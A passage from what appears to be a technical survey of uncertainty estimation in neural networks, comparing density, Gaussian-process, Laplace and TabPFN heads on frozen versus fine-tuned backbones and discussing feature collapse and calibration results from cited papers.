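The balanced labels improved transfer in five of six cases, and for Gemma and Llama they did so despite a lower score on the original dataset. This is consistent with the ordinary probes having relied on shortcuts. But the two kinds of probe also read the model at different positions, one at the end of the answer and the other at the added word, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

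## Density and Gaussian-process heads trained with and without freezing

A head that predicts errors needs labelled examples of those errors, and it may fail on data that differ from them. Density and Gaussian-process heads don't need such examples, because they measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. But they can't distinguish an unfamiliar input from a familiar one if the backbone gives both the same features.

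Charpentier and colleagues trained density and Gaussian-process heads on both frozen and trainable backbones. Freezing did not reduce accuracy, but it made the density head's epistemic score much worse at detecting unfamiliar images. Freezing hardly affected the Gaussian-process head. Later methods keep the whole network frozen and recover some of the missing information from its earlier layers.

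### Feature collapse

Suppose every input has two coordinates, and its class depends only on whether the first is positive or negative. A network can classify perfectly with the single feature $z = x_1$. If the second coordinate stays between −1 and 1 in the training data, the input (2, 50) is far from every training example, but it has the same feature value as (2, 0), which is an ordinary input.

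This is feature collapse, and it limits every head that uses only the final features. For a backbone $f$ and any uncertainty head $u$,

$$f(x) = f(x') \;\Rightarrow\; u(f(x)) = u(f(x')).$$

A Dirichlet head, a Gaussian head and a density model would all give (2, 50) the same uncertainty as (2, 0). In real networks the features are usually close rather than identical, so a head could in principle separate the inputs, but it would have to respond sharply to tiny differences.

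Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network on almost exactly this problem. They used spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer's weights can stretch the distance between two points. With a tight limit, the last hidden layer separated two points that differed only in the second coordinate. With a looser limit, it merged them, but an earlier layer still separated them.

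The usual way to prevent collapse during training is to keep distances between features roughly in line with distances $d$ between inputs:

$$L_1\, d(x, x') \;\le\; \|f(x) - f(x')\| \;\le\; L_2\, d(x, x').$$

The lower bound rules out collapse, and the upper bound keeps similar inputs close together. Spectral normalisation can provide both in a network with residual connections, where each layer outputs $x + g(x)$. If $g$ scales distances by at most 0.5, it can cancel at most half of the distance between two inputs, so the layer preserves at least half.

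*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) showed that training a Gaussian process together with its backbone can make feature collapse worse. Once the model fits the data, the main term left in the loss is the log-determinant of the matrix of similarities between training examples, with the noise variance added to the diagonal. For two examples and a noise variance of 0.1, the log-determinant is 0.19 if their similarity is 0 and −1.47 if it is 0.99. Training can therefore lower the loss by moving features closer together. Freezing the backbone prevents this, but its features may already have collapsed.

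### A density head and a Gaussian-process head

The Natural Posterior Network, or NatPN, uses the density of the training features to set the concentration of a Dirichlet. A normalising flow, which is a chain of invertible transformations, learns the density $p(z)$, and a linear layer with softmax outputs class probabilities $\chi_k$. NatPN multiplies the density by a constant $N$ to get an amount of evidence, $n = N p(z)$. It then adds a uniform prior worth $n_0$ examples, so the Dirichlet parameters are

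$$\alpha_k = \frac{n_0}{K} + n\,\chi_k.$$

Take three classes, a prior worth 3 examples, and an image to which the linear layer gives the probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05.

| Evidence $n$ | Dirichlet parameters | Concentration | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 88.3, 5.85, 5.85 | 100 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 1.27, 1.015, 1.015 | 3.3 | 0.38 |

A density must integrate to 1, so raising it around the training features lowers it elsewhere. This constraint tends to keep NatPN's evidence low far from the data, and the Dirichlet meta-model and ETN have no equivalent mechanism.

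DUE, short for deterministic uncertainty estimation, uses a Gaussian process. This is a distribution over functions in which the values at two feature vectors are more strongly correlated the closer the vectors are. A common choice for the correlation is

$$k(z, z') = e^{-\|z - z'\|^2 / 2s^2},$$

where $s$ is the length scale. If the prior variance is 1 and the function's value at a single point is certain, the variance at another point is $1 - k^2$. That is 0.01 at a distance of $0.1s$, 0.63 at a distance of $s$, and almost 1 at $3s$.

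An exact Gaussian process on $n$ training examples takes time proportional to $n^3$. DUE reduces this to $m^2 n$ by replacing the examples with $m$ learned reference points, called inducing points. Van Amersfoort and colleagues needed only ten inducing points for CIFAR-10, and their model ran 3% slower than an ordinary classifier.

In the version Charpentier and colleagues tested, the classifier applies softmax to the Gaussian process's mean and ignores its variance. Distance from the inducing points therefore affects the score only through the mean, which returns to its prior value far from them.

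### Frozen against joint training on CIFAR-100

Charpentier and colleagues first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy. They then attached a head and either froze the backbone or trained it together with the head. Both setups started from a pretrained backbone, so the comparison does not test training from scratch.

The table gives the results for NatPN. AUROC is in percent, averaged over five unfamiliar datasets. It is given first with the entropy of the class probabilities as the score, then with the evidence as the score.

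| NatPN version | Accuracy | Brier score × 100 | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 72.0% | 42.2 | 75.1 | 53.5 |
| Joint | 71.1% | 41.1 | 75.2 | 63.9 |
| Frozen, last layer reset | 71.8% | 41.0 | 74.6 | 61.9 |
| Joint, last layer reset | 71.6% | 40.8 | 75.4 | 69.0 |

Freezing gave slightly higher accuracy and a slightly worse Brier score. It had a much larger effect on the evidence score, NatPN's measure of epistemic uncertainty, which became 10.4 points worse at detecting unfamiliar images. But entropy detected these images better than evidence in every version, and freezing made almost no difference to its performance.

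The averages also overstate how well the evidence score works. Every version scored 100 on one of the five datasets, which consists of house numbers with pixel values far outside the normal range. Without that dataset, the average falls to 41.9 for the frozen version, which is worse than guessing, and to 54.9 for the joint one. On the celebrity portraits in CelebA, the AUROC was 24.4 with freezing and 28.9 without, so a random portrait received more evidence than a random familiar image about three times in four.

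Resetting the last layer means giving it random weights and retraining it. In the frozen version, a layer that comes before the density model presumably adapts to it, which may explain why the evidence score rose by 8.4 points. Changing the density model had a larger effect in a separate test on CIFAR-100, where replacing a simple normalising flow with a more flexible one raised the evidence AUROC from 51.0 to 72.9. The frozen features may therefore contain useful information that a weak density model does not capture.

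DUE's average AUROC was 74.8 with a frozen backbone and 74.7 with joint training. Resetting the last layer changed these figures by less than half a point.

Charpentier and colleagues recommend training the backbone and head jointly, with separate learning rates. Their abstract calls this "decoupling" the two, which is easy to mistake for freezing the backbone. For one of the two heads, they chose a backbone learning rate 500 times lower than the head's, so the backbone was close to frozen. Their table and text disagree about which head this was.

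NatPN's usual training schedule also includes a long phase with a frozen backbone. On CIFAR datasets, the backbone and head train jointly for 20 epochs, then the head trains alone for 200. Joint training probably helps because it gives the density model better features, to which the head can then adapt. The emotion-recognition system discussed earlier had no final head-only phase, and its flow head did badly after fine-tuning.

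### Better pretraining and constraints on the backbone

Pretraining data mattered at least as much as the choice between freezing and joint training. Charpentier and colleagues trained ResNet-50 backbones jointly with each head on CIFAR-100, after different kinds of pretraining.

| Pretraining data | NatPN accuracy | NatPN AUROC, evidence | DUE accuracy | DUE AUROC, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
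| None | 78.5% | 85.8 | 72.4% | 80.0 |
| 10% of CIFAR-100 | 67.3% | 78.5 | 63.9% | 72.4 |
| All of CIFAR-100 | 76.3% | 76.9 | 76.4% | 81.7 |
| ImageNet | 84.2% | 89.1 | 82.4% | 90.2 |

ImageNet pretraining gave the best results in every column. The other rows are harder to compare because the runs with little or no pretraining had 200 epochs of joint training instead of 20. This may be why NatPN did better without pretraining than after pretraining on CIFAR-100 itself. The experiment did not test frozen backbones, so it does not show whether a frozen ImageNet backbone would have done as well.

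Newer backbones helped too. With NatPN, EfficientNetV2-S reached 88.4% accuracy, although it has fewer parameters than ResNet-50. Increasing the number of features generally improved accuracy, but with too many, training became numerically unstable and detection got worse.

The evidence for constraints against collapse is mixed. Van Amersfoort and colleagues compared Gaussian-process heads on CIFAR-10 with and without spectral normalisation and residual connections, using SVHN as the unfamiliar data. The AUROC was 95.8 with the constraint and 87.6 without it. For a second kind of Gaussian-process head, the figures were 95.9 and 49.8. However, the constrained network was a Wide ResNet and the unconstrained one a VGG-19, so the constraint may not account for the whole difference.

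Charpentier and colleagues tested the two ingredients separately and found that residual connections accounted for most of the benefit. They selected stretching limits of 4 and 5, which are too loose for the argument above to guarantee the lower bound. The full constraint improved detection on simple datasets such as MNIST, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a set of tissue images.

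Constraining the features also reduced accuracy when the test data shifted. For example, a network trained on grey digits can ignore colour and still recognise coloured digits. If a constraint forces the features to encode colour, the coloured digits are easier to flag as unfamiliar but harder to classify. Charpentier and colleagues also trained backbones so that a second network could reconstruct the input from the features, but this did not prevent feature collapse even on toy data.

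All of these constraints require control over the backbone's training. Someone who has only a finished network needs a different remedy.

### Gaussian processes on every hidden layer

For regression, Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Vecchia Gaussian Process Ensembles on Internal Representations of Deep Neural Networks*, fit a Gaussian process to each hidden layer of a frozen network. Like the Dirichlet meta-model, their method uses several depths in case the last layer has lost something. It works as follows:

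1. Run the training examples through the network and store the output of every hidden layer.
2. For a new input, find the nearest training examples in each layer's space. In the chemistry tests below, this meant 200 or 400 neighbours.
3. Use each layer's neighbours and their known targets to compute a mean $\mu_k$ and a variance $\sigma_k^2$.
4. Combine the layers, with weights $\beta_k$ that sum to 1:

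$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_k \frac{\beta_k}{\sigma_k^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2 \sum_k \frac{\beta_k\, \mu_k}{\sigma_k^2}.$$

If a layer collapses inputs that have different targets, its Gaussian process can model the differences only as noise, so its prediction has a high variance and little influence on the combined prediction. Suppose an early layer predicts 2 with a variance of 0.04, a collapsed layer predicts 3 with a variance of 1, and both have a weight of 0.5. The combined prediction is then 2.04.

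In a demonstration on points along an S-shaped surface, the network's first layer separated two groups of points that its last layer merged. The mean squared error was 0.065 for the network and 0.018 for the combined Gaussian processes, so the early layer held information that the network's output had lost.

The method also improved the predictions of Chemformer, a chemistry model pretrained on 100 million molecules and then fine-tuned on three tasks. The root mean squared error fell from 0.57 to 0.35 for solubility in water, from 2.23 to 1.30 for the energy of dissolving, and from 0.73 to 0.60 for solubility in fat. The combined predictions were better than the network's on two of four tabular datasets and slightly worse on the other two.

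The reported likelihoods are harder to interpret. For water solubility, the NLL was about −2.0, but a Gaussian with constant variance and an error of 0.35 could not have an NLL below 0.37. Either the predicted variances separate easy molecules from hard ones extremely well, or the NLL and the error use different units.

Unlike a variance head, this method replaces the network's prediction, so it does not suit users who need the original output. It also needs the original training data, or at least a smaller validation set, when it makes predictions. The main experiments do not test whether it detects unfamiliar inputs.

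### Choosing one layer before the collapse

The probabilistic skip connections of Jimenez and Katzfuss apply a similar idea to classifiers, using one layer instead of every layer. The chosen layer should still separate the classes well but not yet have collapsed. Jimenez and Katzfuss measure collapse by dividing the variance of the features within classes by the total variance.

| Layer | Cat features | Dog features | Variance within classes | Total variance | Ratio |
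|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0, 4 | 6, 10 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |
| Last | 1.9, 2.1 | 7.9, 8.1 | 0.01 | 9.01 | 0.001 |

Assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean gives the right answer in both layers. The method considers only layers with a ratio above 0.2 and picks the one where this rule is most accurate on validation data, so here it would pick the middle layer.

A full covariance matrix for the chosen middle layer of a ResNet-50 would have 131,072 rows, so Jimenez and Katzfuss first compress the layer's output. They then fit two models to the compressed features: a Gaussian for each class, which measures how familiar an input is, and a linear layer with a Laplace approximation, which predicts the class.

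On CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet, the new output lowered the ECE from 2.3% to 0.5% and the NLL from 0.150 to 0.136. Accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.8%. Retraining the network with spectral normalisation left the ECE at 2.2%. The comparison does not include temperature scaling.

The detection test used networks trained on clear and ambiguous handwritten digits, with pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar data. With VGG-16, which has no residual connections, the AUROC rose from 93 with the last layer to 100 with a middle layer. With ResNet-18, it was 99 for the original network, the middle layer and a network retrained with spectral normalisation. Digits and clothing are easy to tell apart, so these results don't show how well the method works on more similar data.

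The selection rule also measures only how much familiar images of the same class differ from each other, which is a proxy for how well a layer separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. A layer could preserve those differences and still give some unfamiliar images nearly the same features as familiar ones.

### Uncertain activations that keep the prediction

Bergna and colleagues use Gaussian-process activations to add uncertainty inside the network without changing its mean output. They run the training data through the frozen network, store the inputs to the activation functions at one or more layers, and compress these vectors into inducing points with k-means clustering. For a new image, the method finds the 50 nearest inducing points and uses the Gaussian-process formula to compute a variance for every unit.

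The mean stays the same because the Gaussian process has the original activation function as its prior mean and that function's own values as its data. The two agree everywhere, so the data give no reason to adjust the mean. The variances then pass through the remaining layers by simple rules. In a linear layer with weights $W$, for example, output $j$ has the variance

$$v_j = \sum_i W_{ji}^2\, v_i.$$

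With weights of 2 and −1 and input variances of 0.1 and 0.4, the output variance is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

This design can help against collapse in later layers. The Gaussian process measures distance between whole activation vectors, so an unusual vector raises the variance of every unit in the layer. Some of that variance can reach the output even if later layers ignore the units that made the vector unusual.

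Bergna and colleagues attached the method to networks trained on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN as the unfamiliar data. Each cell gives the AUROC and the time for the whole test set. VaLLA is a more elaborate variational form of the Laplace approximation.

| Method | ResNet-44 | ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 88.5 (0.8 s) | 92.4 (0.9 s) |
| Last-layer Laplace | 89.5 (1.0 s) | 93.4 (1.2 s) |
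| Gaussian-process activations | 93.1 (2.9 s) | 95.3 (3.3 s) |
| VaLLA | 92.8 (273 s) | 96.0 (364 s) |

Detection using the activations came fairly close to VaLLA's in about a hundredth of the running time, although VaLLA scored 94.0 against 90.7 on the smaller ResNet-20. VaLLA also had a lower NLL on both networks in the table.

Calibration did not always improve. On MNIST, the original network's ECE was 0.5%, and with the new activations it was 1.6% in one of the paper's tables and 4.9% in another. The guarantee about predictions also may not hold for the class probabilities, because the method computes them by softening the logits in the same way as the multi-class Laplace approximation, and this can change the order of the classes. The mean logits still give the original prediction.

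On MNIST, detection was better with the new activations in later layers. The AUROC was 91.5 at the first of four layers, 93.3 at the third and 95.1 at the last, although the last layer had the worst NLL, at 0.117 compared with 0.068 for the third. In the language model Llama 3.2 3B, later layers also detected a change of text source better, with a dip in the middle of the network. If collapse were the main problem, earlier layers should have done better. The last layers of these networks apparently still contained enough information for detection, while variance added early may lose some of its signal on the way to the output.

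The main cost is memory. For a layer with 3,072 units, 100,000 inducing points take up about 1.2 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

### Widening a Laplace head for robot policies

*Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a last-layer Laplace approximation to pretrained robot policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The features that reach the last layer only need to help predict the next movement, so they may have lost other information about the scene or the instruction.

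The remedy is to append embeddings that the policy has already computed from its images, instruction and joint positions. The mean weights for these extra features are zero, so the robot's actions stay the same, but the weights are uncertain, so the features contribute to the variance.

Suppose a widened head has one original feature and one added feature, while the plain head has only the original. The Laplace approximation uses 100 examples in which the original feature is always 1 and the added feature is always 0. With a prior variance of 1 and unit noise, the variances of the widened head's two weights are 1/101 and 1. For a new input with features 1 and 2, the plain head gives a variance of about 0.01, the same as for the training examples, while the widened head gives about 0.01 + 4 × 1 = 4.01. With the same data and prior, the widened head's variance is never smaller than the plain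 head's.

They tested this on ten simulated tabletop tasks, each with a specific, a default and a vague instruction. The robot succeeded less often as the instructions became vaguer. All the uncertainty estimates stayed nearly flat with the plain head, while all but one rose with the widened head. This shows that the embeddings restored information about the wording, but not that the estimates measure vagueness itself, because the vague instructions were also less familiar. The researchers had fitted both heads partly on successful attempts with the specific instructions.

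They also address how uncertainty builds up while the policy generates a movement in many small steps. An earlier method, BayesDiff, treats the weights as independent of the movement generated so far, so it underestimates the total variance. For example, if each of 10 steps contributes a tenth of the same random error, the total has that error's full variance. Treating the 10 contributions as independent gives only a tenth of it, and with 100 steps only a hundredth. On three simulated manipulation tasks, BayesDiff recovered 6% to 23% of the reference variance, while the new method, which tracks the dependence, came within 0.2% of the reference.

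On nine tasks from LIBERO-90, another simulated benchmark, the better of its two versions predicted with 79.4% accuracy whether an attempt would fail, the highest accuracy among methods that need only one trained policy. It was still the most accurate when the other methods also used the widened head, but with the plain head it only matched the best of them. It took 1.85 seconds per decision on one policy and 3.38 seconds on another that plans more movements at once, which is too slow for many real-time uses.

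## Head-only training against retraining the whole network

Freezing the backbone made the density head's epistemic score worse but did not lower its accuracy. But the backbones in that comparison had already learned the same task. When the task is new, the frozen features may not suit it, and the choice between training only a new head and fine-tuning the whole network matters more. Full fine-tuning usually gives higher accuracy on data like the training set but can give lower accuracy on data that differ from it. The evidence on calibration is mixed, and in several comparisons temperature scaling removes much of the difference between the two methods.

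### Accuracy on familiar and shifted data

Before 2022, researchers mostly used linear probes to study what a network's features contain, and fine-tuned the whole network when they wanted accuracy. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found that full fine-tuning can be less accurate than a linear probe on images that differ from the training data. They started from backbones pretrained on unlabelled images or, for CLIP, on captioned images. They then trained on one kind of image, such as sketches, and tested on new images of the same kind and on shifted ones, such as photos and paintings of the same objects.

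Fine-tuning averaged higher accuracy than linear probes on familiar data (85.1% against 82.9%) but lower accuracy on ten shifted test sets (59.3% against 66.2%). The table shows four of the shifted sets and includes a combined method that trains the head first and then the whole network.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | Probe, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
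| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 (new photos collected in the same way) | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL10 | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| Living-17 (animals, such as black bears) | Other varieties, such as polar bears | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| DomainNet sketches | Photos, clip art and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Mean of all ten | | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

Three test sets account for most of the gap. The probe beat fine-tuning by 24 points on DomainNet and by 18 on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, but by only about one point on average over the other seven. Fine-tuning did better on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, where the test images closely resemble the training images. On DomainNet, fine-tuning also did worse than the probe on familiar sketches, possibly because there were only about 20,000 of them.

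### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar and colleagues explain the result with a linear model, in which the features are $z = Bx$ and the output is $v^\top z$. Suppose one step of gradient descent, with learning rate $\eta$, uses a training input $x$ with target $y$. The features of any other input $x'$ then change by

$$\Delta z' = 2\eta\,(y - v^\top Bx)\,(x^\top x')\,v.$$

The argument follows from this formula:

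1. A new head starts with random weights, so its errors, $y - v^\top Bx$, are large. The first steps therefore change the features a lot.
2. The change is proportional to the overlap $x^\top x'$. If $x'$ lies in a direction that no training input covers, its features stay as they were.
3. The head adapts to the changed features of the training data. It no longer fits the unchanged features of other inputs, even if the pretrained features were perfect for them.

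Suppose the target is $x_1 + x_2$, and the pretrained network has a single feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, with both coefficients equal to 1. The feature already equals the target, so the correct head weight $v$ is 1. Every training input is (1, 0), so training stops when $v b_1 = 1$, and $b_2$ never changes. With very small steps, $v^2 - b_1^2$ stays constant, which determines the values of $v$ and $b_1$ at which training stops.

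| Initial head weight | Final head weight | Final $b_1$ | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 0.35 | 1 | 2.85 |
| 1 (from a linear probe) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correct answer is 1 for both inputs. All three versions fit the training data perfectly, so neither the training loss nor a validation set of familiar inputs would reveal the error on (0, 1).

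For the linear model, Kumar and colleagues proved that when the pretrained features are good enough, fine-tuning's error on shifted data stays above a positive bound throughout training, so early stopping cannot eliminate it. They checked this on real networks by choosing the stopping point and learning rate that gave the best accuracy on the shifted test data, which isn't possible in practice. Fine-tuning still averaged 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for linear probes.

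The feature measurements support the explanation less strongly. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The features of familiar images moved more, as predicted, but only by 13%. In the linear model, features in directions the training data doesn't cover don't move at all. Real photos of black bears and polar bears share many directions, so we should expect a smaller contrast, but it could have other causes too.

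The argument also depends on good pretrained features, because freezing them preserves their faults too. With an older backbone that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet, fine-tuning beat the linear probe on shifted Living-17 images, by 71% to 66%.

### Training the head first

The remedy is to train the head on frozen features until it fits, then unfreeze the backbone and fine-tune the whole network. The errors are already small by the time the backbone is unfrozen, so the features change less. On Living-17, they changed by only 0.0011 for familiar images and 0.0009 for shifted ones.

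This two-stage method averaged 85.7% accuracy on familiar data and 68.9% on shifted data, better than either method alone. It takes hardly more computation than fine-tuning, because the first stage trains only a linear layer. On ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues gave each stage half the usual number of epochs, so the total was the same. Their proof that the method works covers only the case where the pretrained features are perfect, and in that case a linear probe would already be enough.

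They compared accuracy but not calibration. *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* later measured both for CLIP on ImageNet. CLIP can also classify without training on the task by comparing an image with a written description of each class. The last two columns are averages over five shifted test sets.

| *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2023) | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, shifted | ECE, shifted |
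|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 68.3% | 5.7% | 58.4% | 7.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 81.5% | 8.8% | 57.5% | 21.9% |
| Probe, then fine-tuning | 82.5% | 5.1% | 59.9% | 14.7% |

When the head was trained first, the ECE fell on both kinds of data, but on shifted images it was still twice that of the untouched model. The paper's own method had an ECE of 7.9% and an accuracy of 62.6% on shifted images, partly because it trains the network to match a slowly updated copy of itself. None of these figures include temperature scaling.

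The benefit did not appear in a language model. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) tested RoBERTa on RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The ECE was 21.2% with fine-tuning and 21.7% with the two-stage method, and temperature scaling lowered these to 5.1% and 5.5%. With LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, training the head first raised the ECE from 11.9% to 18.1%, but after temperature scaling the ECE was 6.2% with LoRA alone and 5.7% with the two-stage method.

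The paper traces this overconfidence to the size of the head's weights. Training only the head raised their norm from 0.78 to 31, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 0.78. A linear head probably needs such large weights because the pretrained features of different sentence pairs are nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.996. Large weights help protect the features in the second stage, because the features then need to move only slightly to change the logits. But they also produce large logits and therefore high confidence. Temperature scaling works so well on this problem because it is equivalent to dividing the head's weights and bias by a number $T$.

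Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan compared all three methods on three image datasets in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (2023). Calibration error in the table is the root mean square gap between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. The anomalies in the last column include noise, textures, indoor scenes and house numbers.

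| Training data | Method | Calibration error, familiar | Calibration error, shifted | AUROC, anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Linear probe | 4.1% | 13.0% | 62.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning | 3.3% | 7.7% | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Probe, then fine-tuning | 4.8% | 11.4% | 65.1 |
| DomainNet | Linear probe | 3.6% | 7.4% | 86.8 |
| DomainNet | Fine-tuning | 16.3% | 36.2% | 88.4 |
| DomainNet | Probe, then fine-tuning | 4.3% | 11.0% | 90.2 |
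| Living-17 | Linear probe | 6.9% | 8.8% | 99.1 |
| Living-17 | Fine-tuning | 11.3% | 7.1% | 97.9 |
| Living-17 | Probe, then fine-tuning | 2.2% | 12.6% | 99.2 |

No method is best throughout. The linear probe had the best average rank for calibration on familiar data, and fine-tuning had the best on shifted data, despite its very poor result on DomainNet. On CIFAR-10, keeping the features close to the pretrained ones seems to have made anomalies much harder to detect. A perfect average over seven kinds of anomaly is suspicious, but the gap of more than 30 points is too large to ignore. The two-stage method is therefore not a safe default for uncertainty, even though it has the best accuracy.

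Pretraining seems to help calibration more reliably than any of these choices. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated on shifted data than networks trained from random weights, regardless of the correction method applied afterward. The study attributes this to pretraining rather than model size. Correction still helped, especially when the data used to fit it included images from unrelated classes.

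### TabPFN as a head

The heads above are linear layers trained by gradient descent. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data*, replaced them with TabPFN, a transformer that classifies rows of a table and needs no training on the new task. It works as follows:

1. Run the labelled examples and the new example through the backbone.
2. Compress the features with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance.
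3. Give TabPFN the compressed features of all the examples, plus the known labels.
4. Read off the class probabilities for the new example after a single pass.

TabPFN's weights never change, but the labelled features must stay available for every prediction, as they must for the Gaussian processes on hidden layers.

TabPFN learned from a huge number of synthetic datasets. In each one, it predicted the labels of some rows from other, labelled rows, with negative log-likelihood (NLL) as the loss. The best possible prediction under this loss averages over all the labelling rules that fit the labelled rows, weighted by how plausible each rule is. Suppose all three labelled photos with a certain feature show cats. An ordinary head can lower its loss by pushing the probability of "cat" for such photos towards 1. If every share of cats from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand, averaging gives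 a probability of 4/5. This difference should matter most when there are few examples.

Zhang and colleagues first compared nine heads on frozen backbones for images, text and sound, in 22,820 combinations of dataset, backbone and settings. TabPFN had the best average rank for both NLL (2.1) and ECE (2.9). Its average rank for accuracy was 3.3, just behind logistic regression at 3.2.

They then fine-tuned three backbones, one for each type of data, on ten-class tasks. They tested each network with its own linear head, then replaced that head with TabPFN applied to the new features. The table averages the results of LoRA and full fine-tuning.

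| Labelled examples per class | Accuracy, fine-tuned network | Accuracy, frozen backbone with TabPFN | Accuracy, fine-tuned backbone with TabPFN | ECE, frozen with TabPFN | ECE, fine-tuned with TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 20 | 67% | 71% | 74% | 7% | 7% |
| 50 or 100 | 91% | 88% | 91% | 4% | 4% |
| 400 or 1,000 | 94% | 92% | 95% | 4% | 2% |

The fine-tuned networks with their own heads had an ECE of 13% to 23%. With few examples, they were also less accurate than the frozen backbone with TabPFN. This is consistent with the losses from fine-tuning on ten ImageNet photos per class in the ETN experiments. With more examples, fine-tuning produced better features, which TabPFN could use. The comparison slightly favours TabPFN because it received all the labelled examples, whereas the linear heads trained on 80% of them and used the rest to decide when to stop training.

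On recordings of spoken digits, changing the features helped more than changing the head. The backbone had learned from general sounds, so its features fitted speech poorly. With 20 examples per digit, a linear probe reached 53.9% and TabPFN on the same frozen features reached 76.4%. LoRA with a linear head reached 92.5%, and adding TabPFN raised this to 94.8%. TabPFN's gain on the frozen features shows that a poor linear-probe result doesn't prove the features lack the information.

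Direct fine-tuning also had an inflated ECE on the same recordings. With 50 examples per digit, full fine-tuning was 98% accurate but had an ECE of 79.5%, because no prediction had a confidence above 0.25. The head's learning rate was low, and training stopped once validation accuracy no longer improved, before the logits had grown. Scaling the logits with a single temperature lowered the ECE to 1.6%, while TabPFN reached 0.9% without temperature scaling.

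### Temperature scaling and prediction sets

Zhang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning comparison with temperature scaling for every head. They now also held out 20% of TabPFN's examples to fit the temperature. The two kinds of head then had similar ECE, but TabPFN's NLL was still somewhat lower on images (0.134 against 0.146) and sound (0.103 against 0.116).

The result was similar on frozen backbones. With 100 examples per class, temperature scaling lowered logistic regression's ECE from 6.5% to 2.0%, below the 2.7% of unscaled TabPFN. Scaling lowered TabPFN's ECE to 1.8%. Logistic regression still had a higher NLL (0.319) than unscaled TabPFN (0.261). Part of that gap may come from the compression to 96 features, which suits TabPFN but lowered logistic regression's accuracy from 91.4% to 89.7%.

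TabPFN did worse on prediction sets, the classification counterpart of the conformal intervals described earlier. A prediction set lists several classes and should contain the correct one at least 90% of the time, so smaller sets are more useful. After fine-tuning, sets averaged 5.06 to 6.23 of the ten classes with TabPFN and 3.79 to 5.95 with the linear heads.

This mostly results from how the method builds the sets. It adds classes, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a threshold, which was close to 1 for TabPFN. If the probabilities are 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 and the threshold is 0.995, the set needs all four classes. If a head gives one class a probability of 1, the set contains only that class, even if the class is wrong. In a test on frozen backbones, TabPFN's sets contained the correct class 99.7% of the time, far more often than necessary. A randomised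 version of the method, which sometimes leaves out the last class, reduced this to 91.4%. TabPFN's average set then shrank from 5.51 classes to 1.39, the same as for logistic regression.

These experiments use only in-distribution data, so they do not test whether TabPFN's calibration holds under the distribution shifts that Kumar and colleagues studied. The fine-tuning results also come from just three pairs of backbone and dataset.

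### Training only the answer letters of a language model

A language model's output layer is also a linear head. It has one row of weights for each token, and multiplying a row by the last hidden state gives that token's logit. To answer a multiple-choice question, one can compare the logits of the answer letters after a single pass, without generating text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Large Decision Models* whether training those rows alone is enough.

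They froze Qwen3.5-9B and trained only the 26 rows for the letters A to Z, which hold about 106,000 parameters, compared with about 40 million for LoRA. They trained both methods on the same questions, first from a basic collection and then from a broader one that adds many invented decision rules. The test questions came from other sources. The first four columns give accuracy in percent, and the last two give ECE in percent on the held-out sources.

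| Training | Held-out sources | Typed-Decisions | New decision rules | Human-labelled test | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 63.5 | 52.5 | 69.4 | 17.1 | 6.5 |
| Letter rows, basic data | 66.2 | 64.2 | 52.7 | 69.5 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| LoRA, basic data | 69.7 | 69.8 | 64.5 | 72.8 | 23.8 | 4.3 |
| Letter rows, broader data | 66.2 | 64.9 | 52.2 | 69.5 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
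| LoRA, broader data | 71.6 | 72.2 | 66.1 | 75.0 | 10.0 | 2.7 |

On new decision rules, LoRA with the broader data gained 13.6 points and the letter rows gained nothing. The letter rows' largest gain on any test was 1.3 points, compared with 8.7 for LoRA on the same test. However, on a further benchmark of 13 tasks, LoRA fell from 73.7% to 71.6% with the broader data, while the letter rows stayed level. Chen and colleagues attribute that drop to a few unstable tasks.

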